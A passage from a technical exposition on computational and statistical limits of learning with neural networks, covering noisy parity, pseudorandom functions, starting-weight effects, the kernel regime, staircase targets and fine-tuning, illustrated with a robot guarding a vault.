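Parity becomes one of them when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor reverses one label in ten at random. Elimination works only if every equation it uses is correct. With 40 switches, 40 random equations are all correct about 1.5% of the time, so the engineer could retry a few hundred times and test each answer on new patterns. With 1,000 switches, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The fastest general algorithm that Reyzin describes takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly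 better than exponential. Most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this. Cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes that would be insecure if such an algorithm existed.

Parity is much easier to learn when the learner can choose its own patterns. It can turn on one switch at a time and check whether the label is odd, repeating each test if the labels are noisy. A *pseudorandom function* is hard to learn even with this ability. It has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, even on inputs the algorithm chooses. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs better than chance could make that distinction, so no such learner exists.

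Small neural networks can compute some pseudorandom functions. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, use this to prove that no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size ReLU network with a certain fixed number of layers, even if the algorithm may ask for the network's output at any input. A robot in reinforcement learning also chooses its own actions, and this result implies that free experimentation would not let it learn every such target. The proof requires one of two standard assumptions to hold:

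- *Decisional Diffie-Hellman* (DDH) is the assumption that a secret number which two people compute from public messages looks random to an eavesdropper.
- *Learning with errors* (LWE) is the assumption that linear equations are hard to solve when their answers contain small random errors. It resembles noisy parity, with remainders after division by a larger number than 2.

Smaller networks are already hard to learn when the learner receives only random examples. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, show this for three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs. They assume that *local pseudorandom generators* exist. These stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random, although each bit of the string depends on only a few bits of the seed. The proof hides the seed in the target network's weights. Each example specifies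 which few bits of the seed to read, and the label is the resulting output bit. A learner that could predict the labels of new examples could therefore be used to distinguish the string from a random one, which contradicts the assumption.

One candidate pseudorandom generator takes the parity of a few bits and the majority of a few others, then takes the parity of the two results. As of 2021, it had withstood all known attacks.

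*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows that, under the same assumption about local generators, the target networks remain hard to learn even after random noise is added to every weight. This suggests that the hardness does not depend on an unusually unlucky choice of weights.

Chen and colleagues obtain two hardness results for networks with two hidden layers. The first is a statistical query bound that needs no assumption. They start from parities and convert them to continuous inputs. The target network treats the sign of each input as a bit, and its output drops to zero if any input is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. The second covers all efficient learners but assumes that *learning with rounding* (LWR), a variant of LWE in which rounding replaces the random errors, is hard. Even networks with one hidden layer are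 hard to learn if the labels contain a little random noise, according to *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024), which assumes that a continuous version of LWE is hard.

| Hard class of targets | Learners that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Parities | Statistical query learners | None |
| Networks with two hidden layers (Chen and colleagues) | Statistical query learners | None |
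| Parities with some wrong labels | All efficient learners | Noisy parity is hard |
| Three-layer networks (Daniely and Vardi), also with noise in the weights (Daniely and colleagues) | All efficient learners | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Networks with two hidden layers (Chen and colleagues) | All efficient learners | LWR is hard |
| Deeper networks of fixed depth (Chen and colleagues) | All efficient learners, even if they choose the inputs | DDH or LWE |
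| Networks with one hidden layer and slightly noisy labels | All efficient learners | Continuous LWE is hard |

### Cryptanalysis by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several kinds of cryptography, so the assumptions in the table need checking. The two results without an assumption hold regardless of any such attacks.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The learning results do not assume that either is secure.

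The findings that Anthropic shared in November come closer. They include a quantum algorithm for some problems about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie LWE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes some lattice schemes fast, and that it outperforms older attacks only at sizes far larger than those in use. That is reassuring for encryption in practice, but the hardness results for learning concern what happens as n grows, so an attack that works only at enormous sizes could still refute one of them.

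The LWE assumption remains credible for other reasons. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, which ordinary LWE is based on, and treats this as evidence that those lattices are secure. The new attack also needs a quantum computer, whereas neural networks train on ordinary ones. LWR is closely related to LWE, so the same evidence supports it indirectly.

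The Cryptography Incident Review Group also refers to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, which is still slower than any polynomial. Noisy parity has had an algorithm with roughly this running time since 2003, and researchers still regard the problem as hard.

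DDH is more doubtful. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but they said the new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. DDH underlies some of the older cryptography that those standards are meant to replace, so it may be affected. Chen and colleagues' result would still hold if DDH failed, since it needs only one of DDH and LWE. Neither company has disclosed an attack on noisy parity or local generators.

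### Which targets the bound covers

Kearns's theorem shows that every efficient statistical query learner fails on some parity in the class, but that parity can differ between learners. The variance bound is somewhat stronger because it shows that the gradient carries almost no information about a typical parity in the class. Neither result settles whether a particular parity is hard to learn from random starting weights, which depends on the symmetry of those weights.

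Ordinary targets usually give gradient descent a much stronger signal. For goal A with 100 switches, the correlation between the right answer and any single switch is about 0.08. Putting slightly more weight on any switch therefore improves the prediction a little, and a few hundred examples are enough to detect the improvement. Abbe and Sandon expect similar correlations in photographs. The objects in a picture are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel, and training can build on that correlation.

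Correlations between the targets in a class do not guarantee that training will succeed. Abbe and Sandon construct a class of random functions plus two constant functions, where each constant function has a small probability of being drawn. The cross-predictability of this class is fairly high because two draws are sometimes both constant, yet nearly every target in it is unlearnable. Shamir argues that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets are enough on their own to make learning feasible with standard methods, and that explaining why training works in practice requires assumptions about both.

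Classes that look easy can also contain hard targets. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "if the alarm is off and the door is locked, do nothing". With 1,024 facts to test, a tree with 1,023 tests can encode the parity of any ten of them, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. So an objective that can be written as a modest list of rules is not necessarily learnable.

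People also create unlearnable targets on purpose. Suppose a robot must open a vault only for visitors who enter a valid one-time code, generated from a secret key by a pseudorandom function. If the robot could learn to recognise new codes by training on past ones, a thief with the same records could too. The engineer has to give the robot the key instead, or connect it to a device that checks the codes.

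## How starting weights, architecture and batch size change what is learnable

If goal B is known to depend on all 100 switches, the statistical query bound no longer applies, because the bound concerns picking one function out of a large class and this class has only one member. A program can "learn" that function without using the data, by always computing the parity of all 100 switches. Shoshani and Shamir point out that the same is true of any fixed function. A fixed target can therefore be hard only relative to a particular kind of network and particular starting weights. Ordinary networks do fail to learn the parity of all the switches, mostly because of how engineers choose the starting weights.

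### Gaussian starting weights

Engineers usually draw starting weights from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero. Shoshani and Shamir's proof that noisy gradient descent makes almost no progress on parity assumes such weights and one hidden layer. It applies to the parity of any sufficiently large set S of switches, including the set of all switches. The loss is minus the average product of the output and the correct label, so it is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for a perfect one. After training, the loss is almost certainly still within exp(−|S|/18) of zero, where |S| is the number of switches in S. With 2,000 switches, all of them in S, and 2,001 neurons with starting weights of a typical size, a million steps move the loss less than 10⁻⁴⁸ of the way from 0 to −1.

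The proof starts with a single neuron. The slopes for its incoming weights depend on the correlation between the parity and whether the neuron is active. For Gaussian weights and no constant term, the average squared correlation is below 6·exp(−|S|/4). To show this, Shoshani and Shamir take two random switch patterns and calculate how often a random neuron is active on both. This frequency depends only on how many switches the patterns agree on, and can be written as a power series in that agreement. Multiplying by the two parities and averaging cancels every term with a power below |S|, because those terms involve too few switches to cover S. The remaining terms are exponentially small.

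The slopes are large in some regions, and training might still reach one. For example, a neuron with weight 1 on every switch in S and 0 on the rest is active when most of S is off, and its activity can have a correlation of about 1/√|S| with the parity. Shoshani and Shamir rule out training reaching such a region by comparing it with a random walk, in which the noise alone moves the weights. Where the slopes are tiny, the noise hides them, so training moves much like the random walk, which almost never enters the rare regions with large slopes in a reasonable number of steps.

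The theorem needs the simple loss because squared error makes the neurons' weights depend on one another, which breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on. It also assumes that the noise added at each step is as large as the starting weights, which is far more than in real training. For 100 switches and 101 neurons with starting weights of about 0.1, the theorem applies only if S contains more than 600 switches. Since there are only 100, it does not cover the vault. Training fails in experiments at around 30 bits, so the difficulty probably begins at far fewer bits than the proof can show. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, and they leave the case of SGD open.

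### Networks that treat all inputs alike

A simpler argument works for parities of about half the switches. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, and every switch connects to every neuron in the first layer, then relabelling the switches does not change the chance of success. With 100 switches, a network that can learn the parity of switches 1 to 50 can therefore learn the parity of any other 50 equally well. Learning this one parity would require the ability to learn all of the roughly 10²⁹ parities of 50 switches, which the statistical query bound rules out.

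Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), turn this argument into a general measure. For each k, they average the squared correlations between the target and all parities of k switches. The alignment C is the largest of these averages. It is 10⁻²⁹ for the parity of 50 switches out of 100, and about 0.006 for goal A (most switches on). Training needs roughly 1/C gradient steps, unless the steps are very large compared with the noise.

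Abbe and Boix-Adserà conclude that a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights can do noticeably better than a trivial guess only if the target has a noticeable correlation with the parity of a few binary inputs, or of nearly all of them. Whenever such a correlation exists, some network with two layers of weights can beat the trivial guess, so extra depth does not help with this.

This argument requires the data to have the same symmetry. Random switch patterns have it, but photographs do not, because shuffling a photograph's pixels destroys the image. Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data typically lack such symmetry, so their results may not apply to real data.

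They also use symmetry to prove one of the few hardness results for SGD on single examples. The target is the number of switches that are off minus the number that are on, modulo 8, and the labels contain some random noise. Suppose the switches in an unknown set T are rewired so that on counts as off and off as on. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, the network learns the rewired target exactly as well as the original. The rewiring changes the difference by 4 times the number of switches in T that are on, minus the constant 2|T|. Modulo 8, the first term is 0 if that number is even and 4 if it is odd. Anyone who has learned the rewired target can therefore tell whether the number is even or odd, which solves the noisy parity problem, and that problem is presumably hard.

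An engineer can also look for signs of failure before training starts. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, square each neuron's correlation with the target and average the result over random draws of the starting weights. They call the largest of these averages the *initial alignment*. They prove that if it shrinks faster than any inverse power of n, the number of inputs, noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network does no better than guessing. The theorem covers the target only after irrelevant inputs are added, for instance to bring the total from n to n^1.1. The proof needs these extra inputs because it relabels the inputs to produce many similar targets. The parity of 100 inputs stays the same however those 100 are relabelled, but when there are 200 inputs in total, it is one of about 10⁵⁹ similar parities.

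Lower initial alignment generally went with lower accuracy in their experiments, some of which used convolutional networks (which process images in small neighbourhoods of pixels). But low alignment does not always prevent learning. If each neuron applies a polynomial of degree k to the weighted sum of its inputs, a product of k + 1 inputs has no correlation with any neuron at the start, yet gradient descent can learn it when k is small. The theorem covers ReLU neurons but not these polynomial neurons.

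### Starting weights of +1 and −1

The parity of all the switches becomes learnable if each incoming weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2025) that a network with one hidden layer then reaches perfect accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. A single step is enough when only the output weights are trained, using the full average gradient. The one-step result requires on the order of d⁴ ReLU neurons for d switches, or d² if the neurons' outputs are capped.

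A neuron with these weights adds up 100 terms, each +1 or −1. Flipping any switch changes the total by exactly 2 and reverses the parity, so the possible totals, −100, −98 and so on up to 100, alternate between odd and even patterns. Because ReLU responds differently to totals on either side of its bend, the neuron's output correlates with the parity, and this correlation shrinks only like 1/√d. With Gaussian weights, each switch changes the total by a different amount, so odd and even patterns are thoroughly mixed across the range of totals and the correlation almost vanishes.

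The effect persists when the starting weights have random errors of up to about 1/d, but large enough errors of a fixed size make the problem exponentially hard again. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 switches, using SGD with batches of 64. Accuracy fell as they added more Gaussian noise to the ±1 starting weights. The networks didn't learn when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 instead, or when some were set to zero. Abbe and colleagues also prove that networks with Gaussian starting weights fail to learn any parity of at least half the switches, even with much less noise in each step than Shoshani and Shamir's theorem requires. This proof, too, covers only the simple correlation loss.

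Setting the starting weights by coin flips does not help a network learn the parity of an unknown 50 out of 100 switches, because these weights are symmetric, so the relabelling argument still applies. If the engineer knew which 50 switches mattered, she could connect the neurons to those alone and make the target the parity of all their inputs, but she would then be supplying S, the set of relevant switches, through the wiring.

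### Single examples and exact arithmetic

An engineer who does not know S can still succeed if she is free to design the whole network. Abbe and Sandon prove that if some efficient algorithm can solve a learning problem from examples, then SGD on single examples can solve it too, given a suitable network of polynomial size whose starting weights do not depend on the target function.

Abbe and Sandon's network works like a small computer. Some of its weights serve as memory. Other parts carry out the steps of the algorithm, and training leaves them unchanged by design. Still others make each gradient step overwrite chosen memory weights. Such a network could identify S by carrying out Gaussian elimination on the switch patterns. However, a correct prediction produces no gradient, so the network would fail to record that example. To avoid this, the network can rely on examples with one of the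 two labels when learning parities, and for other problems Abbe and Sandon add random bits to the inputs.

The construction relies on training on one example at a time. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that for larger batches, the outcome depends on how precisely the computer calculates gradients. Suppose each slope lies between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. In a batch of b examples, one example can change the average by about 1/b.

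If bρ is less than 1/8, the rounding is fine enough to recover exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property. A specially designed network can use these counts to extract a single example. It counts the examples that begin with a certain string of bits and lengthens the string from batch to batch until only one example matches. It can then read that example's remaining bits from the batch averages. With access to single examples, the network can again imitate any efficient learner.

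Suppose SGD uses batches of b examples and rounds gradients to precision ρ. If bρ² is well above the logarithm of the product of the number of steps and the number of weights, rounding hides the difference between the batch gradient and the gradient over all the data. SGD is then no more powerful than a statistical query algorithm.

With ten bits of precision, ρ is 1/1,024. Training can then escape the statistical query limit in principle with batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the limit applies only from around a million examples, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Neither result covers the sizes in between. Precision matters as well as batch size, because with sufficiently exact arithmetic even gradient descent on a whole training set can imitate any efficient learner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the lower bounds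 as results about noisy descent on averages over all possible data. Extending them to a concrete training algorithm requires a further proof that those averages would be enough to reproduce the algorithm's behaviour.

These ways around the limits probably matter little for ordinary networks. Networks with Gaussian starting weights failed to learn the parity of 50 switches when trained with batches of 64, and the remainder-by-8 problem is hard even for SGD on single examples. Small batches make the information available, but a network also needs a mechanism for using it, and nobody has shown that one arises from ordinary random weights.

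### Starting weights that carry knowledge

Which goals gradient descent can instill depends on the architecture, starting weights, batch size and precision, so a claim that some goal cannot be learned is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

Pretrained models begin fine-tuning with weights that are neither independent nor symmetric. Swapping the words "vault" and "carpet" throughout the fine-tuning data would give a pretrained language model a different and probably harder task, while the two versions would be equally hard for a network with random weights. The relabelling argument therefore fails for pretrained models, and Shoshani and Shamir's theorem does not apply to them either.

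Suppose earlier training has left the robot with 1,000 neurons that each compute the parity of a different set of switches. If one of those sets is S, its neuron has a correlation of 1 with the target and the others have a correlation of 0, so gradient descent can pick it out using about a hundred labelled patterns. If S is not among the sets, all 1,000 neurons are uncorrelated with the target, and none of them helps on its own. Pretraining on text can plausibly produce neurons for locked doors, diamonds and fire drills, which people write about. It is very unlikely to produce one for a secret set of switches, since there are about 10³⁰ possible sets.

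## Fixed features and learned features

If none of the robot's 1,000 neurons computes the parity of S, training has to build one that does. This requires changing the network's *features*, the quantities it computes from its inputs and combines into an output. Some training runs barely change the features and only adjust how the network combines them. Such runs can learn much less, and mathematicians can calculate how much less.

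### The kernel regime

Suppose training moves the weights only slightly, from w₀ to w. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, so the network's output f(x; w) is approximately

f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀).

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output, not the loss, at the starting weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The entries of g(x) act as fixed features, and training determines how much of each to add.

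Let rᵢ be the error on training example i, the output minus the correct answer, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Very small gradient steps then move the weights at the rate

dw/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ g(xⱼ),

where t is training time. This changes the output on example i at the rate g(xᵢ) · dw/dt, and the error changes at the same rate because the correct answer is constant. Substituting gives

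drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′),

or dr/dt = −K r for short. K is the *tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. If K stays fixed, the solution is r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0).

For example, suppose K is 1 between each of two switch patterns and itself, and ½ between the two. If the robot's answers are too high by the same amount on both, each correction helps the other, and the errors shrink like e^(−1.5t). If one answer is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the corrections partly cancel, and the errors shrink like e^(−0.5t). By t = 4, training has removed 99.8% of the error in the first case and 86% in the second. These differences in speed affect the order in which networks learn functions.

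The equation dr/dt = −K r holds in any network at any moment, provided K is computed from the current weights. In the *kernel regime*, K barely changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, many small changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks of ordinary size on 128 images of handwritten digits and found that the weights of wider networks moved less relative to their starting size.

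Besides width, the scale of a network's output affects how much its weights change during training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduce an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron one. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved, because tiny weight changes were enough to correct the output. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights had to grow, and they turned towards the directions of the three target neurons. This second kind of training is called *feature learning*.

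### What fixed features cannot do

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues calculated how many examples a fixed kernel needs to learn a target function. They assumed that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions and that the kernel treats all directions alike. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights meets the second condition at any depth. If the number of examples lies well between nᵏ and nᵏ⁺¹, the kernel can learn at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k.

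A kernel that treats all directions alike needs about a million examples to learn a cubic in 100 inputs. A general cubic of this size has about 177,000 coefficients, and the kernel needs enough data to estimate nearly all of them because it cannot concentrate on the few directions that matter.

In their experiments, models with fixed random neurons did no better than a constant guess on a simple quadratic, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Models built from the tangent kernel's features learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic. A network with first-layer weights tailored to the cubic did much better, so suitable weights exist for the cubic too.

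Fixed features can fail to approximate even a single neuron efficiently. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) prove that for any distribution of features, as long as none is exponentially large, there is a single ReLU neuron that can be approximated well only with exponentially many features or exponentially large weights on them. Gradient descent can learn a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs by turning its weights in the right direction, although most proofs of this leave out the neuron's constant term.

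These results explain why Simon and colleagues consider the kernel regime too pessimistic about how much data ordinary networks need.

### Parities with helpful data

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) compares fixed and learned features on the same problem, which is to compute the parity of a set S of k out of n input bits, where k is odd. In half the examples, all n bits are random. In the other half, the bits in S are either all 1 or all 0, and the rest are random.

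On these special nights, every switch in S matches the label, because S has an odd number of switches and they are either all on or all off. Over all nights, each switch in S has a correlation of ½ with the label, and every other switch has a correlation of 0. The first gradient step strengthens the weights on the switches in S, so the outputs of some neurons depend almost entirely on how many of those switches are on. Later steps combine these neurons into the zigzag that computes parity. The statistical query bound for random patterns does not apply, because S can be identified from averages over this data.

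Fixed features can exploit the correlation only partly. Watching one switch in S gives the right answer on every special night and on half the others, or 75% overall. To do much better, a model must compute the parity itself. As with statistical queries, each feature can correlate noticeably with only a few of the parities. Daniely and Malach use this to prove that, for some set S, the loss with N features is at least

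½ − √N · B / (2ᵏ√2),

where the features lie between −1 and 1 and B is the overall size of the weights on them. A loss of 0 is perfect and a constant output of 0 has a loss of 1. For 61 relevant switches out of 1,000, a million features would need weights of overall size about 10¹⁵ to bring this bound down to zero.

However, their proof that gradient descent succeeds allows k to grow only like the tenth root of n. Ignoring constants, even three relevant switches would require a wall of about 59,000 switches. So the exponential gap between the two methods is proved only for walls far larger than any real one.

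An engineer who doesn't know S cannot arrange such nights on purpose, but they might occur in a real building. If the switches in S shared a circuit, they would often go on and off together.

### Staircases and leaps

Some targets provide this kind of help themselves. Compare two targets whose inputs are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability:

- **Staircase:** y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- **Product:** y = x₁x₂x₃

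Both depend on three of the n inputs. At the start of training, when the network's output is near zero, the slope for a neuron's weight on input xᵢ is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ over the patterns that activate the neuron.

For the staircase, y·x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The constant 1 gives a strong signal immediately, so the neuron starts to respond to x₁. Next, y·x₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃. This averages nearly zero for a random neuron, but not for one that already responds to x₁, so the weight on x₂ grows. Finally, y·x₃ contains the term x₁x₂, which gives a signal once the neuron responds to both x₁ and x₂.

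For the product, y·x₁ equals x₂x₃. A random neuron spreads its weight over all n inputs, so its activity has a correlation of only about 1/n with x₂x₃. The same is true for the weights on x₂ and x₃, and the product has no easier term for the network to learn first.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a number called the *leap*. If the target is written as a sum of products, ordered so that each product adds as few new inputs as possible, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds. It is 1 for the staircase, 3 for the product, and 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃.

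They conjecture that if the target depends on only a few inputs, SGD takes time proportional to n^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, this is about a million for the staircase and a billion for the product. They prove a version of the conjecture for certain targets with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs. The network learns the relevant inputs in sequence as training moves from one saddle point to the next. Abbe and Boix-Adserà had already shown that larger leaps are an obstacle for noisy gradient descent in any network, not just two-layer ones, if training treats all inputs alike.

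So an objective that depends on several facts is easier to learn if some of the facts affect the score on their own. If the vault is somewhat safer with the door locked, and safer still with the alarm also on, the network can learn about the door first.

### The information exponent and reused batches

In 2021, Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues introduced a related measure, the *information exponent*, for targets that depend on n Gaussian inputs only through one weighted sum, z. They write the target as a combination of the polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent, k, is the lowest degree that appears. SGD that uses each example once needs about n examples for k = 1, slightly more for k = 2, and about nᵏ⁻¹ for larger k. The target z³ − 3z has exponent 3, so SGD needs about n² examples to learn it, compared with about n³ for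 a fixed kernel.

In 2024, Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed that using the same batch more than once can remove much of this difficulty. The first step on a batch shifts the network's output on each example by an amount that depends on that example's label y, so the second step's gradient contains terms in y². If y = z³ − 3z, the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36, so y² has an information exponent of 2 and gives a much stronger signal about the direction of z than y does.

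The leap and the information exponent can therefore make ordinary training look harder than it is, because ordinary training usually goes through its data several times. Squaring the labels doesn't help with parity, though, since y² is always 1 when the labels are +1 and −1.

### Hidden progress on sparse parities

A parity of k switches out of n has a leap of k, since it is a single product. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such parities, with n up to 30 and k from two to four. For every combination of network type, problem size, batch size and method of drawing the starting weights, some step size worked in at least 20% of runs, except that transformers and the narrowest networks needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly like n^O(k), close to the statistical query limit.

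In most of the runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that this rise did not come from random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of their million repeated runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

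The better explanation is that training makes steady progress that the accuracy does not show. The slope for the weight on switch i depends on how well the neuron's activity correlates with xᵢ times the parity of S. This product is a parity of k − 1 switches if switch i is in S, because xᵢ cancels, and a parity of k + 1 switches if it is not. A random neuron usually correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, by a factor of roughly n. The weights on the switches in S therefore grow slightly faster from the beginning, but accuracy improves only once they outweigh the others. Barak and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network, the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost all of training.

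An engineer who stopped training on this plateau would wrongly conclude that the robot could not learn the parity of three secret switches. But the loss is just as flat for the parity of 50 switches out of 100, where more training is hopeless. Checking whether the weights on a few switches are growing larger than the rest would be more informative than watching the loss. Barak and colleagues also found that, for larger n, the number of steps grew faster than their small experiments suggested, so n^O(k) may underestimate the steps needed for walls with many switches.

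### Fine-tuning as kernel learning

A pretrained language model already has many useful features, so fine-tuning may not need to build new ones. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They used 14 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was" to a review and comparing the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible".

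They then replaced fine-tuning with a linear model that used the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. On 12 of the 14 tasks, this model consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. On eight of those, fine-tuning itself also stayed approximately in the kernel regime. Their lenient test for this required the kernel to change little and the linear approximation to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

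The kernel did worst at sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. With 16 examples per class, it reached 56% accuracy, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a good prompt makes a task resemble pretraining, so the model needs only a small change to solve it, while with a poor prompt it has to adapt more.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) supports this only in part. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning is not always close to linear. They add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and prove that it limits the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to classify film reviews, a moderate penalty cut the distance the weights moved from 2.5 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%.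 But the measured difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the linear approximation fell by only about a fifth, so the approximation still had substantial error.

Theoretical results support both fixed and learned features in fine-tuning. According to *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), the kernel also becomes stationary for pretrained starting weights as the network gets wider. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), as its title indicates, gives a setting in which fine-tuning creates new features.

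### Fine-tuning and the choice of goals

If fine-tuning mostly stays in the kernel regime, the objectives it can instill depend largely on pretraining. Daniely and Malach's lower bound covers any features that exist before someone picks the secret set S, including a pretrained model's. With 61 secret switches out of 1,000, even a billion features would need weights of overall size about 5 × 10¹³, so this kind of fine-tuning could not instill goal B for most choices of S. Pretraining probably supplies the features for an objective such as keeping the door locked, so fine-tuning could need only a few examples to instill it.

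These experiments did not test whether fine-tuning selects a goal from the concepts the base model already has, though that is plausible. The fixed features in the kernel regime are slopes, one for each weight, and a sum of millions of slopes need not match any concept the model used before.

If the selection account is right, a concept missing from the base model is a safety problem. Suppose the robot should admit only visitors who have passed a new security check that the base model has never encountered. Fine-tuning might instead train the robot to use the nearest criterion the base model's features can express, such as wearing a badge. Harmful objectives could also be easy to instill if the base model has the relevant concepts, even when the engineers' fine-tuning data never mentions them.

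An engineer might estimate in advance which objectives a model would learn quickly, since the kernel K depends only on the starting weights and the examples. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed K from 32 examples per task. For a large set of restaurant and business reviews, the computation took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. Across four tasks, the spread between the kernel's fastest and slowest decay rates correlated with the training loss.

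Such a forecast fails once training leaves the kernel regime, which can happen even on an easy task. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel could sort news articles by topic, yet the best fine-tuning runs with Adam, a standard variant of SGD, were not kernel-like. They attribute this to the larger step size that gave the best accuracy. Engineers who tune for performance may therefore push a model into feature learning unintentionally, which would make the base model's features a less reliable guide to the goals the model can acquire.

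## The order in which functions are learned

Fixed features limit how much a network can learn from a given amount of data and also determine the order in which it learns. Some parts of a target can take thousands of times longer to learn than others. In the kernel example, an error that was the same on both switch patterns shrank like e^(−1.5t), while an error with opposite signs on the two shrank like e^(−0.5t).

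### Splitting the error into parts

Training shrinks each of those two errors without changing its shape. An error with this property is an *eigenfunction* of the kernel, and its rate of decay, λ, is its *eigenvalue*. Any error on the training examples is a sum of eigenfunctions. For example, if the robot's answer is too high by 3 on the first pattern and by 1 on the second, its error is (3, 1), the sum of a shared error of (2, 2) and an opposite error of (1, −1).

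Each part of the error shrinks independently as e^(−λt) under the kernel equation, where λ is that part's eigenvalue. Whatever its starting size, a part takes a time of about 3/λ to shrink to 5% of that size, which is 2 for the shared error and 6 for the opposite error. Functions with larger eigenvalues are therefore learned sooner.

### Waves on a circle

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. Their network is very wide and has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Its kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the eigenfunctions of any such kernel are waves. A wave of frequency k rises and falls k times in one trip around the circle. The eigenvalues are

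- λ₁ = 1/π² + 1/8 for frequency 1,
- λₖ = 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards,
- λₖ = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards.

For large k, the last two formulas are almost the same, so the time needed to learn a wave grows as k². By this rule, frequency 40 takes 1,600 times as long as frequency 1. The ratio from the exact formulas is about 3,570, because the extra 1/8 makes frequency 1 more than twice as fast as the rule implies. The rule is more accurate for comparing higher frequencies. Frequency 39 takes 169 times as long as frequency 3, which matches the rule exactly because 39 is 13 times 3 and 13² is 169.

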